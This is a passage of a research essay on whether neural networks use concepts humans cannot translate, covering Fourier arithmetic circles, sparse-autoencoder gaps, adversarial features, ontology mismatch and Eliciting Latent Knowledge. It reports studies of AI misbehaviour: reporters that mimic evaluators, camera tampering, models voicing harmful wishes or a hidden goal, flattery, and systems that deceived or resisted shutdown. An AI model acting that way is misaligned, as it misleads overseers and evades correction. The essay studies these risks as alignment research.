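An example is 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network never has to subtract 12, because a turn of 420 degrees ends in the same place as a turn of 60. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "circle-wrapping trick".

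To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 is only 30 degrees away and scores 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap because 2 still scores 1 there but 3 scores −0.87. Over both circles, the correct answer totals 2, 3 totals 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

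The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five circles' frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's output.

These features are stable and cause the network's answers, but they fail the third criterion because a few lines of mathematics describe them. They are unfamiliar only as a way of adding. The researchers found them with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular waves, rather than by searching for a concept they had already named. Someone who knew no trigonometry would have seen only a table with 128 numbers for each hour of the clock, with no obvious pattern. How translatable a feature seems therefore depends partly on the mathematics people already know.

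### Circles in language models

Language models add in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that correctly solved between 77% and 98% of sums of two numbers below 100. In all three, the internal activity for a number fits a *helix*, a circle stretched along a line like a spiral staircase. The helix combines one line with four circles, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 27 and 37, share a position on the circle with period 10. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers share one position and all odd numbers share another.

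To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with what the helix formula predicts for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new sum's answer. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, the formula had 86% of the effect of pasting in the real activity. For multiplication by 1.5, the formula had only 66% of that effect, while a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions had 85%. So the model's representation of numbers contains something useful that the helix misses and that nobody has yet described. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note a rival view that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in separate neurons.

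Later work found that models also use the circles outside plain sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained tools to read the circles from addition problems alone, then used them to alter Llama's activity on tasks about cyclic concepts. The answers changed as predicted. Circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every task, even in those with a cycle of twelve. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that different language models learn similar periodic representations of numbers, but that these can work in fundamentally different ways, so the same circles may do different jobs in two models.

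### What sparse autoencoders leave over

Arithmetic is a small part of what language models do. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list other features, but the autoencoders never reproduce a network's activity perfectly, and what they miss can matter a great deal.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on three artificial languages whose rules they had written: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. Each model produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. The researchers then replaced part of each model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. In one set-up, the share of valid strings stayed at 99.9% for arithmetic but fell to 92% for English and 49% for brackets. With another way of enforcing sparsity, it fell to 33% for arithmetic, 0.3% for English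 and 0.01% for brackets. These figures are averages over autoencoders of several sizes, so the best ones did better.

The autoencoders dropped something that the bracket model relied on. But the missing part may not be strange, since the rule for matching brackets fits in one sentence. A gap in a reconstruction shows that the autoencoder failed, which can also happen with ordinary content.

A feature with a good label can have almost no effect on the model's output. Menon and colleagues' autoencoders had a feature that was active exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete, so it looked like the output of a counter. The researchers fixed it at its highest value, at zero, and at its lowest, then let the model finish incomplete expressions. At every setting, the model added four parts to a string that needed four and eight to one that needed eight. A feature for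 adjectives also had essentially no effect on the English model's sentences.

The arithmetic model finishes its expressions correctly, so it must keep track of what is missing. It may store the count in several places, so that changing one has no effect, or the labelled feature may be a by-product of the mechanism the model uses. In either case, researchers could label every feature on the list and still not find the one the network relies on. Menon and colleagues later trained autoencoders with an added reward for features that affect the output, and these often had features that were both readable and causally active. The original failure therefore seems to come at least partly from how researchers train autoencoders.

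Some features have no convincing label. A count of them would be hard to interpret, because some features are artifacts of the autoencoder used to find them. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicates, and single concepts split across several features. A person who tries to label one fragment of a split concept may fail even though the whole concept is familiar. Labels also scored well on a GPT-2 with random weights, so whether a feature has a label is not good evidence about its meaning.

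Another way to look for features with no human meaning is to ask which of its activity a model could put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and others on the "J-space", the patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in a text. These patterns are only part of the model's activity. But the rest could still be familiar to people, who follow rules of grammar they have never stated.

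The features that remain unlabelled are therefore weak evidence that untranslatable features exist. For most of them, researchers have not shown that the feature is stable, that it plays a causal role, or that anyone has seriously tried to describe it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The strongest candidates come from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change real patterns that help to classify ordinary images but that people do not notice. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

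Their definitions cover a choice between two classes, with y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other. A feature f gives each image x a number, and it is *useful* if

E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E is the average over images. In other words, the feature tends to point to the correct class. It is *robustly useful* if it still does so when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

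E[ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A *non-robust* feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the results look mislabelled, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original collection.

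In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so all dogs, for instance, were labeled as the same other animal. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then misclassify ordinary photographs. The new classifier still got 43.7% of them right. On a set of larger photographs from ImageNet, classifiers trained with the random and fixed labels got 87.9% and 64.4% right, compared with 96.6% for one trained with the original labels.

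In a published comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh objected that a slight alteration might also make the visible shape a little more like the new class, and that a classifier could learn from this. Goh found that this could produce a small amount of accuracy in the random version. The fixed version answers the objection because its visible shapes strongly indicate the wrong answer. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups that had doubted the findings later replicated and extended them.

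### Are the image patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how much the result means in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help with many kinds of training, not only learning from labels. They made one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways, including learning from labels, filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise from it. They then divided each network's accuracy at classifying images by the accuracy that the same training reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

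This makes the features less general, but they are still real. A pattern can be good for predicting which photographs are labeled "cat" and still be little help in restoring a photograph's missing corner. The result fits the argument in *Abstractions are not Natural* that what a system learns to distinguish depends on what improves its score.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of adversarial examples. Some alterations exploit patterns in the data, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. To tell them apart, they checked whether an alteration also changed the answers of four networks trained in the same way from different random seeds. The smallest alterations were often bugs, but larger ones mostly used patterns that the other networks had also learned.

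The researchers also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. After these changes, images from a standard attack kept their false class 95% of the time. When the researchers had deliberately made alterations that would not fool the other networks, the attacked network returned to the correct class 86% of the time. At least some non-robust features are therefore stable across images and networks, and altering them changes a classifier's answer.

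The third criterion is harder to judge. These patterns look like noise to people, but people can describe many things they cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues defined the features by how easily an opponent can reverse them, which does not tell us what they contain. Some might have simple descriptions, such as (to invent an example) a faint regular texture that fur leaves in small photographs, while others might need a list of thousands of pixel values. None of these studies tried to describe the patterns one by one, so they do not show whether any pattern is untranslatable.

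The experiments are more informative about the classifier's categories. Its category "cat" matches the human one on nearly all ordinary photographs, but also includes photographs of dogs with a faint pattern added. This clearly differs from the human concept, and the difference is striking because the altered photographs look identical to ones that both people and the classifier label as dogs.

### Do researchers find only what they look for?

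The features researchers report finding in networks are usually familiar, such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, which is odd if networks contain many machine-only concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe. They argue that most methods look only for human concepts. For example, a *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property from a network's activity. Researchers need labelled examples of the property to train it, so they must have the concept first. Other methods start from a fixed list of visual concepts or a written description of a character trait.

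Methods that start without labels can test this explanation. If it accounts for all the familiarity, these methods should find many more features that people do not recognise. The results are mixed. Menon and colleagues gave their autoencoders no grammatical labels, but features for parts of speech and bracket depth still emerged. In the comparison of autoencoders with different seeds, many features that appeared in only one autoencoder were also easy to interpret. However, the Fourier transform revealed an unfamiliar way of adding, and the relabelled photographs revealed patterns that had no names.

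Some of this difference may come from what the networks were trained on. Researchers applied the autoencoders to language models, while the unfamiliar features came from photo classifiers and a network trained only on sums. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect language models to share many concepts with people, because the models learn mostly from human writing. The familiar features in a language model may therefore reflect what it learned as well as how researchers searched.

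Human concepts can also influence which features researchers notice after a search that uses no labels. Menon and colleagues searched their autoencoders' features for ones that matched known parts of the grammar, so they would have paid little attention to a feature that matched nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no search is free of assumptions. For instance, researchers who use an autoencoder that keeps only the most active features at each step are assuming that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Such an autoencoder would tend to discard any concept that the network represents only weakly.

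The bias Pierucci and colleagues describe is real, but nobody knows how large it is. It undermines the inference that nearly all features are familiar because most published ones are, though it is not evidence that unfamiliar ones are common. A fairer survey would randomly sample features that affect a network's behaviour, before anyone had looked at what they respond to, and report how many of those features people could describe well enough to predict their responses to new inputs.

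### What would a convincing case look like?

Researchers have found features that were unfamiliar until someone described them, and categories whose boundaries differ from human ones. They have not yet shown that any feature is impossible to describe in human concepts. The non-robust image patterns come closest, but researchers have not yet made a determined attempt to describe them.

Pierucci and colleagues set out much of what the causal part of a test would require. Researchers should compare changing the feature with changing the network's activity by the same amount in a random direction, since any large disturbance may alter behaviour. When they remove a feature, they need a sensible replacement value, because zero does not always mean the feature is absent. They should also choose the feature and the expected effect on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through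 thousands of features and possible effects will turn up striking matches by chance.

For the descriptive part, researchers could reuse the method suggested earlier for goals, in which some people write descriptions of different lengths and others use them to predict new cases. Several groups should try this, some using language models to propose descriptions. If the feature is untranslatable, people will make many prediction errors even with the longest descriptions.

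A failure to describe a feature would mean little unless the same people could succeed on a hard case with a known answer, such as Nanda and colleagues' network. Researchers could give them that network's internal activity without telling them its task. If they missed the rotations it uses, their failure on the other feature might only show that they had not found the right mathematics. If they worked out the rotations but made no progress on the other feature after much longer study, that would be the first good evidence of an untranslatable feature in a trained network.

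## What happens to a goal when concepts do not line up?

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the concepts of two minds, or of one mind at two times, do not line up one to one. An untranslatable feature would cause a mismatch, but so would much milder differences. AI theorists first encountered the problem while trying to specify a goal for a machine whose model of the world would later improve.

### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

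In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that, given practically unlimited computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because its definition seems exact. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose an agent's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. The agent's model lists every atom with a number for its element and a list of its neighbours, and its goal is to maximise the number of atoms numbered 6 that have four neighbours also numbered 6. Experiments then lead the agent to a better model, which contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, or only quantum fields. No entry in this model has the number 6, so the count is zero in every possible future and the agent has no reason to prefer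 one action to another.

The Arbital entry describes a stranger outcome for an agent that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the results of quantum experiments contains a giant computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

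A person would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no known general formula for it. The step also raises questions that did not come up under the old definition. For example, it is unclear whether carbon-14 counts, since it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The entry compares this to asking how much to value chimpanzees. Once we think of a person as a set of mental abilities, we have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of them, and knowing more about its brain does not settle the matter.

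A goal stated in terms of camera images would still apply after any change in the agent's model of physics, but the agent could achieve it by taking control of the camera and showing itself pictures of diamonds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing the goal as a specification that will match objects in whatever model the agent learns. This works only if the learned model contains something that matches the specification and nothing unintended that also matches it.

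A commenter on the Arbital entry thinks the problem arises only when someone writes a world model by hand and specifies what counts as diamond in it. An agent that had learned what a word refers to could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a fair objection for systems that learn their concepts. Arbital also expects a realistic agent to model the world at several levels, using wings to design aircraft and atoms for chemistry, so a discovery about nuclei need not remove the concept "diamond". But the entry warns that such an agent would probably meet the problem well before it discovered new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

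### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the problem a name and a partial solution for small models. In his set-up, the agent takes an action at each step, the world moves to some hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A model has a table Tˣ for each action x, giving the probability of every next state, and a table A giving the probability of each reading in each state. The goal assigns a value U₀ to every state of the old model.

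To value the states of the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may divide a new state between several old ones, and the translated goal is the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t), taken over the old states t.

He chooses φ together with a second map ψ, which runs from old states to new ones. The aim is for each model to be able to simulate the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's own prediction. The two maps should therefore minimise

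Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in both sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong size. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map de Blanc found matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly between the old second cell (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated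 goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The method works less well for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the purpose was to be one step from the right end, but if it was to be two steps from the left end, the agent should go to the middle. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so the goal did not need to specify which was meant, and the method selects one for reasons unrelated to the goal.

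The slight tilt of the middle cell towards the left is also arbitrary, because the corridor is the same from either end and a mirror image of the map would score equally well. De Blanc's search also stopped at different solutions depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. Some goals should be easier to carry over, including his example of keeping a region at a given temperature. Temperature is a natural latent, so any model that explains the same observations has to determine it.

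### Valuing what nobody can observe

Two minds can face this difficulty even if neither changes its model. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by Wentworth, treats a person as an agent whose values depend on hidden variables in that person's model of the world. For example, people want strangers to be happy, not merely to look happy. Someone may also hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, and never find out.

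Since these variables belong to the person's model, another mind may have nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and who wants the ghosts to be happy rather than merely wanting to believe it. An AI system with an accurate model of the world has no variable for the happiness of ghosts, so it has nothing to increase. If it adopts the person's model instead, it will make worse predictions. The concept "tree" is easier to match, because trees form a pattern that repeats all over the world, and even a very different mind would have reason to notice it.

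Asking people for their judgements only partly helps. Suppose a system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. They would rank a world low if they saw mass graves on the news, but they wouldn't notice a massacre that no journalist reported. The system may learn that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, and an action may not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker who has to judge genetic engineering.

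### The diamond in the vault

The best-known attempt to translate between a machine's model and a human one comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences look good because they keep a thief out, but others look equally good because someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The network predicts the video correctly in both cases, so its internal state must somehow reflect the trick.

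Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the network that uses this internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" When ARC announced the work, it described the main difficulty as learning to match an AI's world model to a human's. A person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The network may instead have a separate variable for each point in space, representing what is there.

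A *direct translator* would search these points for the diamond and report which of the human answers applies. A *human simulator* would work out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and report that. If people can judge all the training questions correctly, the two give the same answers and earn the same scores. They differ when a theft is invisible on camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Any mistakes in people's training labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that many other possible reporters also fit all the training questions.

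A preference for simple reporters favours the simulator over the translator if human concepts differ enough from the network's. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the network's terms, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's length is fixed, and the translator gets longer as the network's model becomes larger and less like ours, so the simulator can end up as the shorter program.

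Another idea is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose a harmless-looking action gives the system a 49% chance of fooling the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, but people think both chances are 1%. The diamond will look safe about half the time. The simulator answers as a person would, putting half of these cases down to tampering and half to real safety. It therefore reports each in about 25% of all cases but almost never reports both together, whereas two independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and real safety in 1%, with no such pattern. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to fake consistency too, but they consider this unsettled. Christiano put the chance that any method could solve the problem in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

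De Blanc's method also fails in the vault example. Suppose the diamond is gone but the camera has been rigged to show it. A person then sees exactly what their model predicts when the diamond is still there. A map that equates the two situations reproduces those predictions perfectly, so de Blanc's criterion favours it. The translation preserves what people see but loses whether the diamond is still there, which is what they wanted to know.

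### Feedback that is never wrong

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

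The problem arises in situations outside training. Suppose the evaluator who gives the rewards makes no mistakes during training but would make one somewhere else. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among agents that perform equally well in training may then produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from faulty code. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference shows only on faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent predicts the verdict instead of answering honestly.

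The first result shows that dishonest agents are possible, but not how often training would produce them. It also does not rule out methods that examine a network's internals or otherwise favour honest agents. More importantly for translation, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share every variable, so the problem they prove does not depend on ontology mismatch. They leave the mismatch to future work, and ask what an honest answer would be when the question is about a variable missing from the agent's model.

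### The observer's translation

The direct translator expresses human concepts in terms of the machine's variables. A hypothesis about the machine's goal has to do the reverse and express that goal in human concepts, and success at the first task does not guarantee success at the second. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions that people can already ask about the outside world, and do not require the system to explain new concepts. A reporter that answered all these questions perfectly could still give identical answers about two plans, even though one serves the machine's goal much better.

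De Blanc's corridor example shows how a goal can be lost when it is translated from one model to another. Suppose a machine uses the five-cell model and its goal is to stand exactly in the middle, while an observer still thinks in four cells. De Blanc's reverse map turns this goal into values of 0, 0.27, 0.28 and 0 for the observer's four cells. To the observer, the machine seems to like both inner cells mildly and almost equally, when it strongly prefers a single place. This observer could find the mistake by counting the machine's steps from end to end.

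The mistake is harder to find when the observer's concept fits every observation so far. For example, some chemists might know about atoms but not neutrons, while a sorting machine's model includes both. The machine's goal is to collect as many carbon atoms as possible that have exactly six neutrons and are bound to four other carbon atoms. About 99% of the atoms in any mined diamond are of this kind, so the machine picks diamond over glass, quartz and graphite, and large diamonds over small ones. The chemists hypothesize that it collects diamond, test this on thousands of stones, and find no exceptions.

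Someone then grows a large diamond from carbon-13, which has one more neutron than ordinary carbon. It passes every chemical test for diamond, but the machine ignores it and takes a small mined stone instead. The chemists could not have predicted this from their records. The mined stones were ambiguous between the two goals, by the definition Friedl and colleagues use for training, because the same choices were best under both. Wentworth makes a similar point about people, whose choices cannot show how much they value things that those choices never affect.

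The chemists can partly correct their hypothesis. The new stone is about 8% denser than a mined one, so they might revise the hypothesis to "it collects diamond, but avoids the dense kind", which would predict many later choices without mentioning neutrons. But they would think of this only after seeing the failure, and they had no reason to make a carbon-13 diamond as a test. In CoinRun, by contrast, the experimenters knew that the coin and the right-hand edge were different, so they knew to separate them in a test.

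This example assumes a machine with an unusual goal, so it is not evidence that training produces one. It does show that a small mismatch in concepts can cause trouble. The goal is unfamiliar to the chemists, but anyone who has heard of neutrons could state it in one sentence. A list of human hypotheses can therefore miss a goal, as the fourth step of the four-step argument concludes, even when the third step is false and people could learn a short description of the goal.

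The chemists also could not safely rely on asking the machine what its goal was. If they trained it to describe its goal by rewarding the answers they thought were right, they would reward "diamond". An accurate answer would have to mention something they had never heard of, so they would probably mark it wrong.

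## Would a trained system's goal be built from strange features?

The carbon-sorting machine's strange goal was an assumption of the example. The second step of the four-step argument is that training would produce such a goal. AlphaZero and image classifiers provide some support for the first step, that networks use machine-only concepts. But AlphaZero used its unfamiliar concepts to pursue a familiar goal, winning at chess, so the second step needs separate evidence.

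### Preferences nobody would have predicted

Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI's thoughts will not be built from human concepts. In a passage that Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls such a system "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In his reply to that essay, he says it would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because both it and people must predict a world that contains electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts about which actions are possible, and least on *reflective* concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. A system with no equivalent of effort might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

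Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so he expects the differences to be largest where they matter most for goals. But not every goal is reflective. Another participant in the discussion mentions a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe, a goal that concerns the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives a system preferences that nobody would have predicted. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares training to natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming, because an instinct to hoard could evolve more easily than a plan to survive and reproduce. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to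 favour whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, whether or not the designers intended it. They cite current language models, which were often rewarded in training for flattering users and seem to have acquired a drive to flatter even where it harms the user.

All these drives are easy to name once someone has noticed them. A biologist might not guess that a beaver acts to stop a sound, but can say so in a few words after seeing it ignore a silent leak. The examples are therefore much better evidence that people will fail to predict a goal than that they will be unable to describe it. Investigators could still leave such a goal off their list.

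The book also expects a system to end up with many drives at once. That would make its goal complex, but not necessarily strange.

### Why a feature without a name could win

Training has no access to names, and a very simple learner shows what decides the outcome instead. Suppose a fruit-sorting robot estimates the reward for picking up a fruit as

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂,

where f₁ is 1 for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit, and f₂ is a feature that nobody has named, with values of 2 and −2. In training, the two features always agree, and the reward is 1 for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit. After each fruit, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error in the estimate multiplied by the feature's value. The second weight therefore grows twice as fast as the first. Starting from zero, the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a correct estimate for every fruit.

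The robot then meets a ripe fruit for which f₂ is −2. Its estimate is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it rejects the fruit. The unnamed feature determined the decision because its values were larger in magnitude, although both features had predicted the reward perfectly. If the values had been swapped, with 2 for ripeness and 1 for the unnamed feature, the estimate would have been 0.6 and the robot would have picked up the fruit. Enough training examples in which the features predicted different rewards would also have corrected the mistake.

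Real networks are far more complicated, but the example helps clarify the disagreement. Both sides can accept that training will use any feature that correlates with success. They disagree about which features are strong and readily available when a system's goals form.

### Knowing a concept without aiming at it

Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long critique of the book's argument, thinks human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives. Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so they must understand "helpfulness" and "honesty" long before developers reward them for being helpful or honest. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it.

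A network that predicts people well will probably represent their values, since these help to explain what they do, but that representation need not influence the network's own choices, just as a detective can understand greed without being greedy. Showing that a model can define honesty, or that a probe can detect honesty in its activity, is therefore weak evidence about its goal. Stronger evidence would be whether the model still chooses honesty when honesty doesn't bring the things that usually accompany it, such as approval. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" fit the training data equally well. Both phrases use human concepts, so even a model that learned the wrong one would have a goal people could name.

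Yudkowsky and Soares answer Carlsmith's kind of argument with "Yes, but this doesn't help much" in another supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…* They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The chance of success rises enormously but is still negligible. The comparison shows how small they think the chance is but gives no way to estimate it. It also concerns whether a system cares about the right things, which is a much more demanding standard than having a goal people can describe, such as the drive to flatter.

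Wentworth's position is easy to mistake for Carlsmith's, but his optimism is only about whether human concepts are available inside the system. It leaves open which of them, if any, training would select. He puts a probability of about 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right that AI systems will have alien ontologies. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks that a faithful description of a human concept in the system's internal language would be very long, and that developers would need great precision to instil it. A system meant to keep humans around might then preserve its own version of "human" and replace people with something that fits it but needs fewer resources. If natural abstractions exist, most human concepts have reasonably short translations and these difficulties shrink. Even so, Wentworth, like Yudkowsky, does not expect current training methods to aim a system reliably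 at whatever its builders intend.

Carlsmith also finds it quite plausible that fully understanding current systems would reveal strange motives. He is less worried about this than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thinks a safe system mainly needs to refuse opportunities to seize power, and might do so reliably for reasons no human shares. Similarly, an image classifier can be dependable without agreeing with people about every picture. He acknowledges that strange motives would make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict.

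### A character, or something beneath it

Marks and colleagues go further than Carlsmith with their persona selection model. During *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict text, and in doing so learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. *Post-training*, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The Assistant's goals would then be of the same kinds as those of people and characters in books. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to arise from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

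Some surprising results fit this picture. A language model trained only to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people. Nothing in the code requires that, but a character who secretly sabotages a program might well have such a wish. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a feature which strongly controlled this change and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. In another case, they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them, so even this odd goal seems to have come from human writing.

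In one view, the underlying network is itself an agent, which plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. People usually picture this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. In the opposite, "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses among the characters. For instance, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism might switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had that goal.

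Marks and colleagues report an experiment that a pure simulation view has trouble explaining. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a question about dice, which the model usually preferred, and tails meant a request for help with mass poisoning, which it usually avoided. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across many pairs of tasks, but the version of the model without post-training usually gave each side about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes. In either case, people can easily name the preference.

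The internal evidence also mostly favours human concepts. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually work well on it afterwards, and one study found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of the new features concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them disproportionately often. The small proportion of new features is also only weakly reassuring, because a goal might depend on just one of them.

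### Goals in tests that people designed

The misgeneralised goals that researchers have reported so far, including the one in CoinRun, have mostly been easy to name. This could be because strange goals are rare, or because of how researchers design such experiments. They think of two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, then build a test in which the two lead to different behaviour. If an agent followed a third feature that correlated with one of those goals, the researchers would probably record the agent as having that goal.

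Carlsmith also observes that, outside such experiments, AI systems that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, staying helpful or harmless, or preserving themselves. He knows of no especially worrying case of a system misbehaving in pursuit of a goal that seemed truly strange. He also complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view without counting good behaviour against it. But a system's apparent reasons are often the ones it states, which may make its motives look more familiar than they are.

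### What a fitted utility leaves out

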